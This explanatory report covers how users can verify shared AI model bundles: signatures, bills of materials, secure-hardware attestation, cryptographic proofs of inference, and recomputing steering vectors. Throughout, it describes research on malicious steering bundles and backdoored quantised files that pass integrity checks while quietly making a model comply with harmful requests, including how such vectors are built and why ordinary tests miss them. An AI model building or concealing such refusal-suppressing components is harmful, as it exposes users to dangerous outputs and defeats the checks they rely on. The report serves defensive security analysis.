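# Verifying shared AI model files: can an end-user confirm that a downloaded bundle behaves as described?

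## What a shared bundle contains and what its description claims

Verifying a shared AI model file means checking that a language model component someone else has published is what the publisher says it is and does what the publisher says it does. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets. Meta, Google, Alibaba and other companies publish the weights of some of their models. Other people then alter these base models, compress them or write add-ons for them, and upload the results, mostly to the Hugging Face website. Here, a bundle is any set of texts, vectors, weights and settings that a publisher distributes with a description of what they do. The description is usually a model card, the page that accompanies the files.

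### A bundle that makes a model reply in Spanish

A user running Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights, might want it to answer in Spanish whatever the language of the question. The user finds a steering bundle for this purpose. The bundle, of a kind described in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), contains contrastive pairs, a steering vector, a steering strength and an equivalence certificate.

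The contrastive pairs are 20 pairs of short texts. One text in each pair asks for something and adds an instruction to answer in Spanish; the other makes the same request without the instruction. The steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal state while the model runs. That internal state, the hidden state, is itself a list of numbers (4,096 for each token in this model), and each layer of the network updates it in turn. To make the vector, the publisher runs all 40 texts through the model, records the hidden state at one chosen layer for the last token of each text, and subtracts one average from the other:

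v = (average hidden state with the instruction) − (average hidden state without it)

The texts in a pair differ only in the instruction, so much of what they share cancels out, and v captures roughly the difference that "answer in Spanish" makes. In *Representation Engineering*, the software developer Willison describes another recipe, by Theia Vogel, which starts from opposed prompts such as "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad" and uses principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the direction in which data vary most. Anyone who wants to recompute a vector therefore needs the recipe as well as the texts.

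The software multiplies v by the steering strength, alpha, before adding it. For Spanish on this model, Aidakhmetov and colleagues used layer 18 and a strength of 3, and added the vector only while the model processed the prompt. These settings matter as much as the vector. When the same team added a lowercase-text vector both during the prompt and at every generated token, even a strength of 2 sent the model into repetitive loops.

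The equivalence certificate lets the user recompute v from the texts and confirm that it matches the published vector. A careful user does this, checks that the texts look natural, tries some ordinary questions, and then starts using the bundle at the recommended strength. A bundle can pass all of these checks and still make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, as Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed by building such bundles.

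### Other components that people share

A system prompt is text that the software places before the conversation, such as an instruction to act as a patient maths tutor. It changes only the model's input, and anyone can read it. A chat template is a short program that turns a list of messages into the single string of text the model processes, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. It can also insert its own text, including a default system prompt. Publishers usually pack the template with the model's other files, so it runs on every request, although many users never open it.

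Adapters change the model's computation. Most use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights in place and adds a small correction to some of them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses W + sBA, where A and B are narrow matrices that the publisher has trained and s is a scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction needs about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original, so an adapter is a small download. It can still change the model's style, its knowledge of a subject or how readily it refuses requests.

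Fine-tuned weights result from training a base model further on new examples. The publisher typically distributes a complete set of weights, any of which may differ from the base model's.

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits. In a common scheme, small groups of weights share a scale factor, and the file stores each weight as a small whole number that approximates the original value when multiplied by the scale. With 4 bits, that number can take only 16 values. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model of 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to a little over 4, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Each rounding error is tiny, but together they change the model slightly and occasionally change an answer. Quantisation is meant to preserve behaviour, whereas a fine-tune or a steering vector is meant to alter it, so a check that suits one may make little sense for the other.

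These components also differ in how much a person can learn by looking at them. A system prompt is in plain language, so a person can read it. A steering vector is a few thousand numbers with no individual meaning, and a quantised model is billions of such numbers.

### Four claims in one description

A card that reads "makes Llama 3.1 reply in Spanish" looks like a single statement. A user who relies on it accepts four.

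| Claim | For the Spanish bundle | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| These are the publisher's files | The named account released exactly these bytes | A hash or signature that the user can trace to the publisher |
| The publisher computed them from the stated inputs | The vector follows from the 40 texts, this model and this layer | Recomputation, or a trustworthy record of the original computation |
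| They have the advertised effect | Ordinary questions get Spanish answers at strength 3 | Trials on a sample of benign prompts |
| They have no other security-relevant effect | No request of any kind gets a more dangerous answer than before | An argument that covers every possible input |

None of these claims guarantees the others. A publisher can sign a vector that was computed from different texts than the ones in the bundle. A stranger can re-upload a vector under a false name, and the user will still get the same vector when recomputing it from the texts. A vector may also produce excellent Spanish even if the description of how it was made is false. Similarly, a quantised file may come from a genuine account, be a faithful conversion and score close to the original on the benchmark, even though the model that was converted already had a hidden fault.

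Trials on ordinary questions can support the claim that a bundle usually produces Spanish, because that claim concerns typical use. The claim that no input makes the bundle do something dangerous covers all inputs, so one counterexample refutes it. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer has about 128,000 tokens, which gives around 10^102 possible sequences of only 20 tokens, and a user can try only a tiny fraction of them. Publishers seldom claim that a bundle has no consequential effects beyond the one described, but users assume it.

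The qualification "security-relevant" is necessary because nearly every bundle has some effect beyond the one described. A Spanish vector, for example, may also shorten answers or make them a little less accurate. Security-relevant effects include complying with harmful requests, leaking private data and inserting insecure code, but which effects count depends on how the user plans to use the model.

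Targeted behaviour is behaviour that appears only on a particular class of inputs or under particular conditions. It can arise by accident, for example if rounding damages a model's handling of one language. A backdoor is targeted behaviour that someone plants on purpose and hides from the user, and its trigger is the input or condition that activates it. A trigger may be an odd phrase that nobody would type by chance, or it may be quite ordinary. In the malicious steering bundles, any harmful request is a trigger, so a user who asks only about recipes and homework never activates the backdoor.

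### How common the sharing is

Steering vectors are a small part of this trade, but using one takes little effort. The main tool is llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on one's own computer. Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023 to run a 4-bit model on a MacBook (Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). In llama.cpp, steering vectors are called "control vectors". Debian's manual page for the program lists options to load one or more control vectors, set the strength of each and choose the layers they act on, alongside similar options for adapters. The program also includes a tool for making control vectors, *cvector-generator*, and a 2026 release extended the feature to the model types that still lacked it, according to the release notes (NewReleases, *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8416*).

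Ready-made control vectors for Llama 3, Mixtral, Mistral Large and other models are available on Hugging Face. One set, *GLM-4.6-control-vectors* by gghfez, is for creative writing. The user loads either a positive or a negative vector, and neither works without a "debias" vector loaded at a strength of exactly 1.0. A description of what such a set does can therefore be true only of the files and settings together.

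Adapters, fine-tunes and quantised files circulate on a far larger scale. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), which cites the company's autumn report. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the descent of 1.86 million of them. In one example, the family of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members over five generations. The base model has 18 direct descendants, of which 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantised versions. A user may therefore download a quantised copy of a fine-tune of a fine-tune, each made by a different stranger.

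Many popular downloads do not come from the model's developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study by Longpre and colleagues of 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025, identified a new layer of intermediaries who quantise, adapt and repackage base models. Among models less than a year old, the most downloaded publisher was lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' models in quantised form. It had 16.4 per cent of downloads, ahead of the Chinese developer DeepSeek with 9.6 per cent. Hugging Face (2026) reported that such intermediaries now steer a meaningful part of what typical users can run. Its later report, as quoted by Constellation Research, says that by the middle of the year Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised builds, had become the third-largest source of derivative models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of the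 same report, counts 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, of which the Qwen team published 54. If that count is right, nearly all of these files come from third parties, and trusting Alibaba gives a user almost no reason to trust them.

### How far users can rely on descriptions

Model descriptions often give users little to rely on. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card, and the median card was 238 words long. A derived model's card also tended to be shorter than its parent's and to contain more template text. Models that disclosed information about their training data accounted for 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 but 39 per cent in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Outsiders cannot repeat the training without that information, so for most fine-tunes they cannot check the claim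 about stated inputs this way.

Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, compared model cards with measured performance. They collected 1,207 Hugging Face models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral, and kept the 500 with the most downloads. Four annotators graded every card on 39 items, from training data to known limitations, marking each as fully present, partly present or absent. The team then ran the models on three standard datasets (tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news) and compared the results with the scores in the cards. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses items in a category or wrongly assigns items to it.

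About 60 per cent of the models had no reported score to compare. Of those that did, about 88 per cent scored lower in the re-evaluation. Almost no card identified its evaluation data, so Kadasi and colleagues had to substitute datasets from a similar domain. A model with an accurately reported score of 0.9 on one set of reviews may well score 0.7 on another, so the study cannot establish their conclusion that the publishers overstated their models' performance.

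A further trial used text that was new to the models: 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly political, which four students labelled by hand. The average F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.74 in the cards. Random guessing among three equally common categories would give about 0.33. Part of the gap must come from the material, since Reddit sarcasm is hard to classify and the students themselves agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The 0.74 also covers only the models whose publishers reported a score. The gap therefore combines the effects of exaggeration, a change of subject matter and noisy labels. Whatever the share of each, a score in a card is a poor guide to how a model will perform on one's own text.

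A card's completeness is also a poor guide to performance. In Kadasi and colleagues' data, it had a rank correlation of 0.62 with downloads but at most 0.23 with performance. Security was the topic the cards covered least, and 96 per cent contained nothing about bias, risks or limitations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), a smaller survey, found some mention of safety evaluation in about 65 of 100 Hugging Face cards, though it was often superficial. Much of the difference is probably due to the choice of models. The 100 most popular sentiment models accounted for over 99.99 per cent of downloads among the 1,207, so most of the 500 cards belong to models that hardly anyone uses. Someone who picks a well-known model will usually find a better card than these averages suggest. However, even a good safety section reports results on prompts that its author chose.

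### What the user has to work with

From here on, this report assumes that the user is a private person or a small organisation with the complete files, the description, and a laptop or a single graphics card. That hardware is enough to run a model of a few billion weights and to recompute a steering vector, but not to repeat a large training run. For an adapter or a quantised file, the user may also have a copy of the base model from a source they trust, and can then compare the two. The user has no access to the publisher's records and does not know whether a trigger exists. A malicious publisher knows the trigger, chooses the recommended strength, and can run every publicly known check on the bundle before uploading it, revising the bundle until it passes.

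## Hashes, signatures and proofs of computation

The first two claims in a bundle's description are that the files are the publisher's and that the publisher computed them from the stated inputs. Cryptographic checks can settle the first claim almost completely and the second in part. They detect any changed byte or substituted file, as long as they cover that file. But they work by comparing numbers, and a publisher can hash and sign a harmful file as easily as a good one.

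### Hashing the files and signing the list

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A user can therefore check a 4-gigabyte download against the publisher's copy by comparing 64 characters.

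A hash check detects tampering only if the user gets the expected hash from somewhere the attacker does not control. Anyone who can replace a file on a web page can usually also replace the hash printed beside it, and the new pair will match. To deal with this problem, the publisher can sign the hash with a private key. Anyone can check this digital signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

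Most bundles have several files, so the publisher signs a manifest, a list of file names with the hash of each file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main standard for this, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The publisher's tool hashes the files in the folder, writes the manifest, signs it and saves the result as a separate signature file, leaving the model files unchanged. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), the user's tool then checks the signature, extracts the expected hashes, recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares the two lists. The whole bundle fails verification if there is any mismatch.

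Publishers can sign with ordinary keys and certificates, or with Sigstore, a public service which lets them sign without keeping a long-lived private key that someone could steal. The publisher logs in with an existing account, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate naming that account, and a public log records the event.

With Sigstore, the user has to tell the tool which account should have signed the model and which login service should have verified that account. A user who accepts whatever name is in the signature file learns only that somebody signed the model. IBM's *Signature verification* page gives the full command for its Granite models, including the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the address of IBM's login service.

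Users have more reason to trust a signature from a company like IBM, because it exists outside the model hub and has a reputation to lose. Many publishers of steering vectors and quantised models are pseudonymous. Their signatures can show that today's release comes from the same account as last month's good one, which gives some assurance to a returning user but very little to a new one.

### Files that a signature leaves out

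A signature protects only the files in the manifest. IBM's command skips two paths that hold version-control records, which poses little risk. Sigstore's *Releases* page lists a broader option that ignores any file in the folder that is missing from the manifest. This helps when a website adds its own files after signing, but the check will also pass if someone slips an extra file into the folder, and some programs may load that file.

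Chat templates, which run on every request, are a particular concern. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), a study of attacks that involve templates, reports that publishers commonly sign only some components, such as the weights, and keep editing templates and metadata afterwards. Signature checks on the weights could not stop the study's attack, but signing the entire release and verifying all of it when the model runs would have prevented it.

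A steering bundle has a similar gap if its signature doesn't cover its settings. If the publisher puts the Spanish vector's layer and strength in a signed configuration file, the user can attribute them to the publisher. If they appear only on the download page, anyone who can edit the page can change them without invalidating the signature.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature, and NVIDIA displays a badge on signed models. IBM still calls its signing experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that automatically signs each model at upload in the name of the uploader's account. Uploaders need no extra step to sign a model, but someone who takes over an account would also get valid signatures.

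Signature checking lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, found that verification during download remains manual. The closest thing to automatic enforcement it found is an add-on that Red Hat distributes for server clusters. A person with a laptop has to install the verification tool, find the correct signer identity and run the command.

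The model developer's signature would also not cover conversions that other people make. Those people can sign their own files, but their signatures do not link the converted file to the original. Signed manifests of the conversion's inputs could help establish that link.

### Bills of materials and chains of records

A signature can cover statements about a model as well as its files. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of statement: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. Each ends with "as attested by identity A". The user first decides whether to trust A, then checks that A made the statement. If the statement later proves false, the signature identifies A as responsible for it.

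An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable record of a model's ingredients and origin, like the parts list of a manufactured product. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined how much of this record could be filled in from what publishers disclose. They collected records of 2.9 million public Hugging Face models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each, they used a generator from OWASP, a software-security organisation, to fill in a standard form from the model's page and files. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69.

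| Field in the bill of materials | Share of models with an entry |
|---|---|
| Name, version, serial number | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Hyperparameters (technical settings) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.2% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, metrics | 0% |

The top and bottom rows probably reflect the generator more than the publishers. Software can produce a serial number for any model. The generator found no metrics for nearly 98,000 models, but about 40 per cent of the sentiment models that Kadasi and colleagues studied reported a score, so it probably fails to recognise metrics in free text. The middle rows are more informative and show that most of these models name no dataset.

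A filled field is not evidence that the entry is accurate either, because the generator copies what the publisher wrote without testing whether the named dataset was the one used. Erfan and colleagues themselves warn users not to assume that a bill of materials is complete because it exists.

In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes a stricter method, a chain of signed records that each contain the hash of the previous one. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, and has not been adopted as a standard. The first record covers the training data. The trainer hashes every document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains, the root of a Merkle tree. Changing any document would change the root. The second record covers the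 weights and refers to the first. An optional third links a quantised file to the weights it came from and gives the rounding error in each layer. The last two are for hosted services. One identifies the deployed model, and the other provides a signature for each output.

Someone running a model at home would use the first three. Starting from the quantised file, the user's tool would check each signature and follow the hashes back to the training data. This would catch a forged link or a record altered after signing, but not a signer who lies. A trainer can sign the root of a clean set of documents and then train on different ones. Sharif's example training record lists zero documents flagged in a screening for poisoned data, and the user has only the signer's word for it. Sharif also places behavioural verification outside the draft's scope.

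### Checking the file and its software before loading

The same file can give different results under different software or on different hardware, and a hash of the file cannot detect these differences. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a small Python tool that writes a manifest when someone saves a model, recording the file's SHA-256 hash, the Python version, the platform and the versions of certain installed packages. Before loading the model, the tool checks the manifest, then the file's size and hash, and then the software versions. It stops if the file has changed, but by default only warns if the software has changed.

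The tool checks files before loading them because some formats, of which Python's pickle is the best known, can run code as they load. A malicious file could do its damage before a check after loading found the problem.

Dhekne tested Modelstamp on 14 software changes. In one, six packages irrelevant to the model changed version while scikit-learn, which the model needed, moved from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, and Modelstamp was meant to report only scikit-learn. It gave the specified result in all 14 cases and in eight cases of tampering and forgery. Dhekne expected several of the forgeries to pass. For example, anyone who holds the secret key that producer and user share can make a valid manifest for a new file. An old version of a model also passes if it comes with its old manifest. These results show that the program works as designed, but they do not estimate how many real attacks it would catch.

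Checking took 0.03 seconds for a 10-megabyte file and 3.3 seconds for a gigabyte. At that speed, a 4-bit model of 8 billion weights would take about 15 seconds, so hashing is fast enough to repeat every time a model loads. Modelstamp's other half, package tracking, is currently less useful for language models. It tracks nine packages, mostly for conventional machine learning, but not llama.cpp or PyTorch, the library that runs many language models. It also does not record graphics drivers.

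Dhekne states that a pass does not show whether the weights contain backdoors, whether the training data were clean, who published the model, or whether it is the latest version. The tool treats the first copy as trustworthy and looks for later changes, so a model that was malicious when first stamped will pass every check.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Hashes describe stored files, while other methods give evidence that a particular program, using particular weights, turned a given input into a given output. Users do not need this evidence for answers their own computers produce. They may want it when someone else did the computing, for instance when a model runs on a company's server or a description reports a benchmark score.

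One method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The hardware hashes the program and signs a statement of the result, called an attestation, with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The program can add hashes of the weights, the input and the output. Anyone who receives the attestation checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer and that the program's hash belongs to software they have examined or trust. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), another individual IETF draft, proposes a standard format for such statements. The draft describes the receipt as evidence and not a verdict, since somebody must still check the attestation of the underlying machine.

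The user then depends on the manufacturer instead of the operator. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the guarantee rests on the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use. It is also limited to hardware with the feature. An ordinary signed receipt from the operator would be simpler but much weaker, because the signer would be the party whose honesty is in question.

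### Proofs that an output came from committed weights

A cryptographic proof can give similar evidence without a trusted chip. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, runs the model and attaches a proof that those weights produced the output. In the zero-knowledge version, the proof reveals nothing else about the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that produces such proofs for models of about 30 billion weights, though the proofs are not zero-knowledge.

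Sable first uses a fixed program to convert the model to an integer version in which every rounding rule is explicit. Language models normally compute with rounded decimal numbers, and the last digits of a result can depend on the order in which a graphics card adds the numbers, but a proof requires each computation to have exactly one correct result.

The operator then commits to the integer weights by encoding them, arranging them in a Merkle tree and publishing the root. Any proof for different weights will fail against that root. If the original weights are public, a user can run the conversion, recompute the root and confirm that the published root belongs to the model they know. Without this check, a valid proof shows only that the operator used some fixed set of weights.

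For the proof itself, the operator runs the model and records the intermediate values, then shows that each follows from earlier ones by the model's rules. Most of the work is matrix multiplication. Suppose the operator says that C is the product of A and B. Checking every entry would mean redoing the work. Instead, each matrix becomes a polynomial that takes the values of the matrix's entries at certain points. If the product is right, the following identity, as given by Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, a similar system, holds at every point (u, v):

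C̃(u, v) = Σₖ Ã(u, k) · B̃(k, v)

If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials. Different polynomials of this kind agree at only a tiny fraction of points, so testing one random point will almost certainly expose the error. A technique called sumcheck lets the operator prove the sum on the right without the verifier computing it. The random points come from hashing everything the operator has committed to so far, so the operator cannot choose convenient ones. Tables of permitted inputs and outputs handle the steps that are not simple arithmetic. Solberg puts the probability of a false claim passing a round of these tests at 2⁻¹⁰³.

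The verifier needs the prompt, the output, the root and the proof, but not the weights. For Qwen2.5-32B and a sequence of 4,096 tokens, producing the proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics card and cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The proof is 135 megabytes, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

That is a lot of computation for everyday use, but the amount needed has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the earlier system zkLLM needed 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B, a model less than a quarter of the size. zkLLM's proofs were far smaller, at 183 kilobytes. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from Anthropic that handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes.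 By default, each FlashProve proof covers the choice of a single token, whereas a Sable proof covers the whole reply.

Another drawback of exact arithmetic is that the proof covers the integer version, which differs slightly from the model people download. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. For two Qwen3 models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A user who runs the ordinary version therefore cannot treat the proof as applying to their own copy.

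Song's FlashProve-Next avoids this by leaving the model's normal arithmetic alone and proving only a random sample of the computation, within a tolerance for rounding. If a share σ of the work is bad, k random samples catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. When σ is one half, 105 samples miss the problem with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The method uses three such sets, 315 samples in all. It suits the fraud Song has in mind, in which a company sells access to one model and secretly runs a cheaper one, because the substitution changes most of the computation. At the default settings, though, the operator could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the detection threshold from a half to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work, and altering one crucial word in a long answer would still fall below it.

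### Tying a proof to one request and one model

A valid proof can be presented as evidence for a different computation. Liao and colleagues study this problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers and often guide its training. If a marketplace pays people according to these scores, the operator might use a cheaper model or present a genuine proof from another request. Their system, VRMaaS, therefore includes the identity of the request, the commitment to the weights, the numerical settings and the version of the checking program in the statement that the auditor verifies. They compared it with an ordinary proof in a wrapper that carried these details outside the verified statement. VRMaaS rejected six kinds of substitution that the ordinary proof failed to detect.

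A complete proof took 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check, for reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and inputs of 128 to 1,024 tokens. When choosing the better of two answers, the provable version made the same choice as the original model 93.5 to 99 per cent of the time.

As with a signed manifest, it matters what the proof covers. The VRMaaS proof starts from the numbers that enter the network's first layer. It doesn't cover turning the text into tokens or the tokens into those numbers, so the auditor must check separately that they correspond to the right text. The proofs will be valid even if the committed reward model gives terrible scores, and Liao and colleagues say they do not claim to prove that the model is well trained, unbiased or aligned.

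### Valid evidence for a harmful model

The malicious steering bundles that Aidakhmetov and colleagues built could come with genuine evidence of every kind described in this section. Their publisher could sign a complete manifest and compute the vector on secure hardware. When the steered model complied with a harmful request, a proof system could show beyond reasonable doubt that the published weights and vector had produced the answer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) makes the same point about quantised files, since someone who plants a backdoor during the conversion can sign the result as validly as an honest person can.

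If the signature is valid and covers every file in the bundle, any fault was already there when the publisher signed it, unless someone stole the publisher's key or account. The signature therefore protects users from tampering by the download site or by anyone who re-uploads the files, but not from the publisher or from a fault that the publisher unknowingly inherited from someone else's model.

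A signed test result from an independent auditor is a different kind of evidence because it concerns behaviour. In CoSAI's scheme this is a property claim, in which the auditor attests that a model with a given hash achieved a given score on a given test. The hash prevents the publisher from passing the test with one file and distributing another. For a steering bundle, the claim would also have to specify the base model, layer, strength and chat template, since a result at strength 3 may not hold at strength 4.

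The auditor can also run tests that most users cannot. It can keep its prompts secret, which makes it hard for a publisher to prepare a bundle to pass them, and it can send thousands of harmful requests, which would probably expose the malicious steering bundles. It would most likely miss a backdoor that responds only to one odd phrase, because it would have to try that phrase by chance.

The user must now trust the auditor's honesty and competence. Secure hardware or a proof can reduce the trust required by showing that the reported answers came from the model with that hash. At Solberg's prices, proving 1,000 answers of 4,096 tokens each from a 32-billion-weight model would cost about $64 and occupy one graphics card for 26 hours, which an auditor could afford. The user would still have to rely on the auditor's judgement in choosing the 1,000 prompts.

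## Recomputing a steering vector and testing its advertised effect

A steering vector is one of the few shared components that users can recompute themselves. Doing so requires a few dozen short texts and a model they already have, so they don't have to trust a signer, chip maker or auditor about how the publisher computed it. The malicious bundles that Aidakhmetov and colleagues built show how much protection this gives and which further checks would have caught them.

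### Recomputing the vector from its texts

The vector is a difference between two averages. For N pairs of texts, in which xᵢ⁺ has the attribute and xᵢ⁻ lacks it, and with h(x) for the hidden state that text x produces, the full formula is

v = (1/N) Σᵢ h(xᵢ⁺) − (1/N) Σᵢ h(xᵢ⁻)

For the Spanish bundle, the user formats the 40 texts with the model's chat template and computes v from 40 short runs of the model. In experiments by Aidakhmetov and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B needed about 17 gigabytes of graphics memory at 16 bits per weight, and Gemma 2 2B, a smaller Google model, needed about 6.

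The term "equivalence certificate" refers to the equivalence between the texts and the vector v, because the texts completely determine v once the model and settings are fixed. Aidakhmetov and colleagues do not prescribe a file format for the certificate. A usable one would have to specify the exact base model, layer, token position and chat template, because changing any of them changes v.

The comparison also needs a tolerance. On the same hardware and software, the two vectors can match to the last digit. On a different graphics card the last digits may differ, and a user who has only a 4-bit copy of the model will get larger differences. The usual way to compare the directions of two vectors is cosine similarity:

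cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between the published vector and the recomputed one is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the user requires a cosine of at least 0.999, at most about 4.5 per cent of the published vector's length can lie in a direction that the texts don't account for. In the malicious bundles, the component that suppressed refusals was 22 to 59 per cent of the vector's length, so this threshold leaves a publisher little room to hide anything. The user should also compare the two vectors' lengths, since doubling a vector's length has the same effect as doubling its strength.

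A match shows that the vector came from the stated texts, model and layer. This rules out both a vector that the publisher computed from other texts and a file that was later swapped or damaged. The steering software will not catch a swap by itself. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight steering tools, including llama.cpp's control vectors, and found none that checks a digital signature or a hash.

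But recomputing the vector cannot reveal a problem in the texts, because the user and the publisher start from the same ones. It also doesn't check the steering strength, which isn't part of the formula. A careful user therefore also reads the texts and tries the vector on ordinary prompts. The trial is needed even when the vector and texts are sound because, except under special conditions, adding v only approximates the effect of the written instruction.

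### A clean and an altered vector in two dimensions

A small example shows how a harmful vector can pass all of these checks. Suppose a model's hidden state has only two numbers. The model answers in Spanish if the first number is above 8, and it refuses if the second is below 0.

An honest publisher's texts give an average hidden state of (5, 1.1) with the Spanish instruction and (1, 0.9) without it, so v = (4, 0.2). A malicious publisher replaces a few words in the texts, which changes the averages to (5, 2) and (1, 0), so v = (4, 2). Anyone who recomputes either vector from its own texts gets exactly the published numbers.

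The user now applies each vector at strength 3, which adds (12, 0.6) in the clean case and (12, 6) in the altered one. A harmless request starts at (1, 6) and a harmful one at (1, −4). Without a vector, the model would answer the harmless request in English and refuse the harmful one.

| Vector | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, (4, 0.2) | (13, 6.6): answers in Spanish | (13, −3.4): refuses |
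| Altered, (4, 2) | (13, 12): answers in Spanish | (13, 2): complies |
| Altered, with the second component removed, (4, 0) | (13, 6): answers in Spanish | (13, −4): refuses |

Testing on harmless requests cannot tell the two vectors apart. These requests start well above the refusal threshold, and the altered vector only pushes them further above it. The vectors also have similar lengths, 4.0 and 4.5.

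A user who knows which direction controls refusals can tell the vectors apart by their cosine with that direction, which is 0.05 for the clean vector and 0.45 for the altered one. The user can also repair the altered vector by removing its component along that direction, which leaves the Spanish effect intact. The same operation would barely change the clean vector.

Real hidden states have thousands of unlabeled dimensions, and refusal does not depend on a single sharp threshold. The user has to estimate the refusal direction, and the estimate may be incomplete.

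### How the malicious bundles fared against the checks

Aidakhmetov and colleagues built altered vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model they chose four attributes that a program can check: Spanish, French, all-lowercase text and bold text. Each of the eight combinations of model and attribute had a set of 20 pairs of texts. The team made three altered versions of each set by replacing a few words, which gave 24 malicious bundles.

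The team compared each altered vector with the clean one from the original texts, at the same strength, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Three language models judged whether each answer to a harmful prompt complied with it, counting incoherent answers as safe, and the majority decided. The judges were unanimous on 96 per cent of the answers to harmful prompts, so the results depend little on the choice of judge. From strengths of 2, 3 and 4, the team chose the one that did the most harm while the bundle still looked plausible, as a malicious publisher would. The compliance figures are therefore close to the worst case within that range.

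| Measure | Clean vectors | Altered vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector matches its texts when recomputed | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance with harmful prompts | Under 11% in seven of eight combinations, 25% in the other | 20% to 55% |
| Advertised effect on harmless prompts | (baseline) | Within 11 percentage points of clean |
| Length compared with the clean vector | (baseline) | 0.96 to 1.20 times in seven of eight combinations, 1.78 in the other |
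| Texts that an AI reader flagged | 0 of 320 | 17 of 960 |

Compliance with harmful prompts rose most for lowercase text on Llama 3.1 8B, from 4 per cent with the clean vector to 55 per cent with the altered one. Across all eight combinations, the increase ranged from 19 to 51 percentage points.

The trial on harmless prompts showed no sign of a problem in seven of the eight combinations. In most cases the altered vector produced the attribute about as often as the clean one. The two largest changes, 11 percentage points for Spanish on Gemma and 8 for lowercase on Llama, were both increases. A real user would have no clean version to compare with and would see only that the vector worked. The exception was lowercase on Gemma, where even the clean vector produced lowercase answers only 14 per cent of the time. A careful user would reject that bundle as ineffective, whether or not anyone had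 tampered with it.

The danger remains when the vector is added at every generated token as well as during the prompt. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested two of the combinations this way, at lower strengths of 1.5 and 1.75. Compliance with harmful prompts rose from 2 to 43 per cent for Spanish on Gemma and from 6 to 40 per cent for lowercase on Llama.

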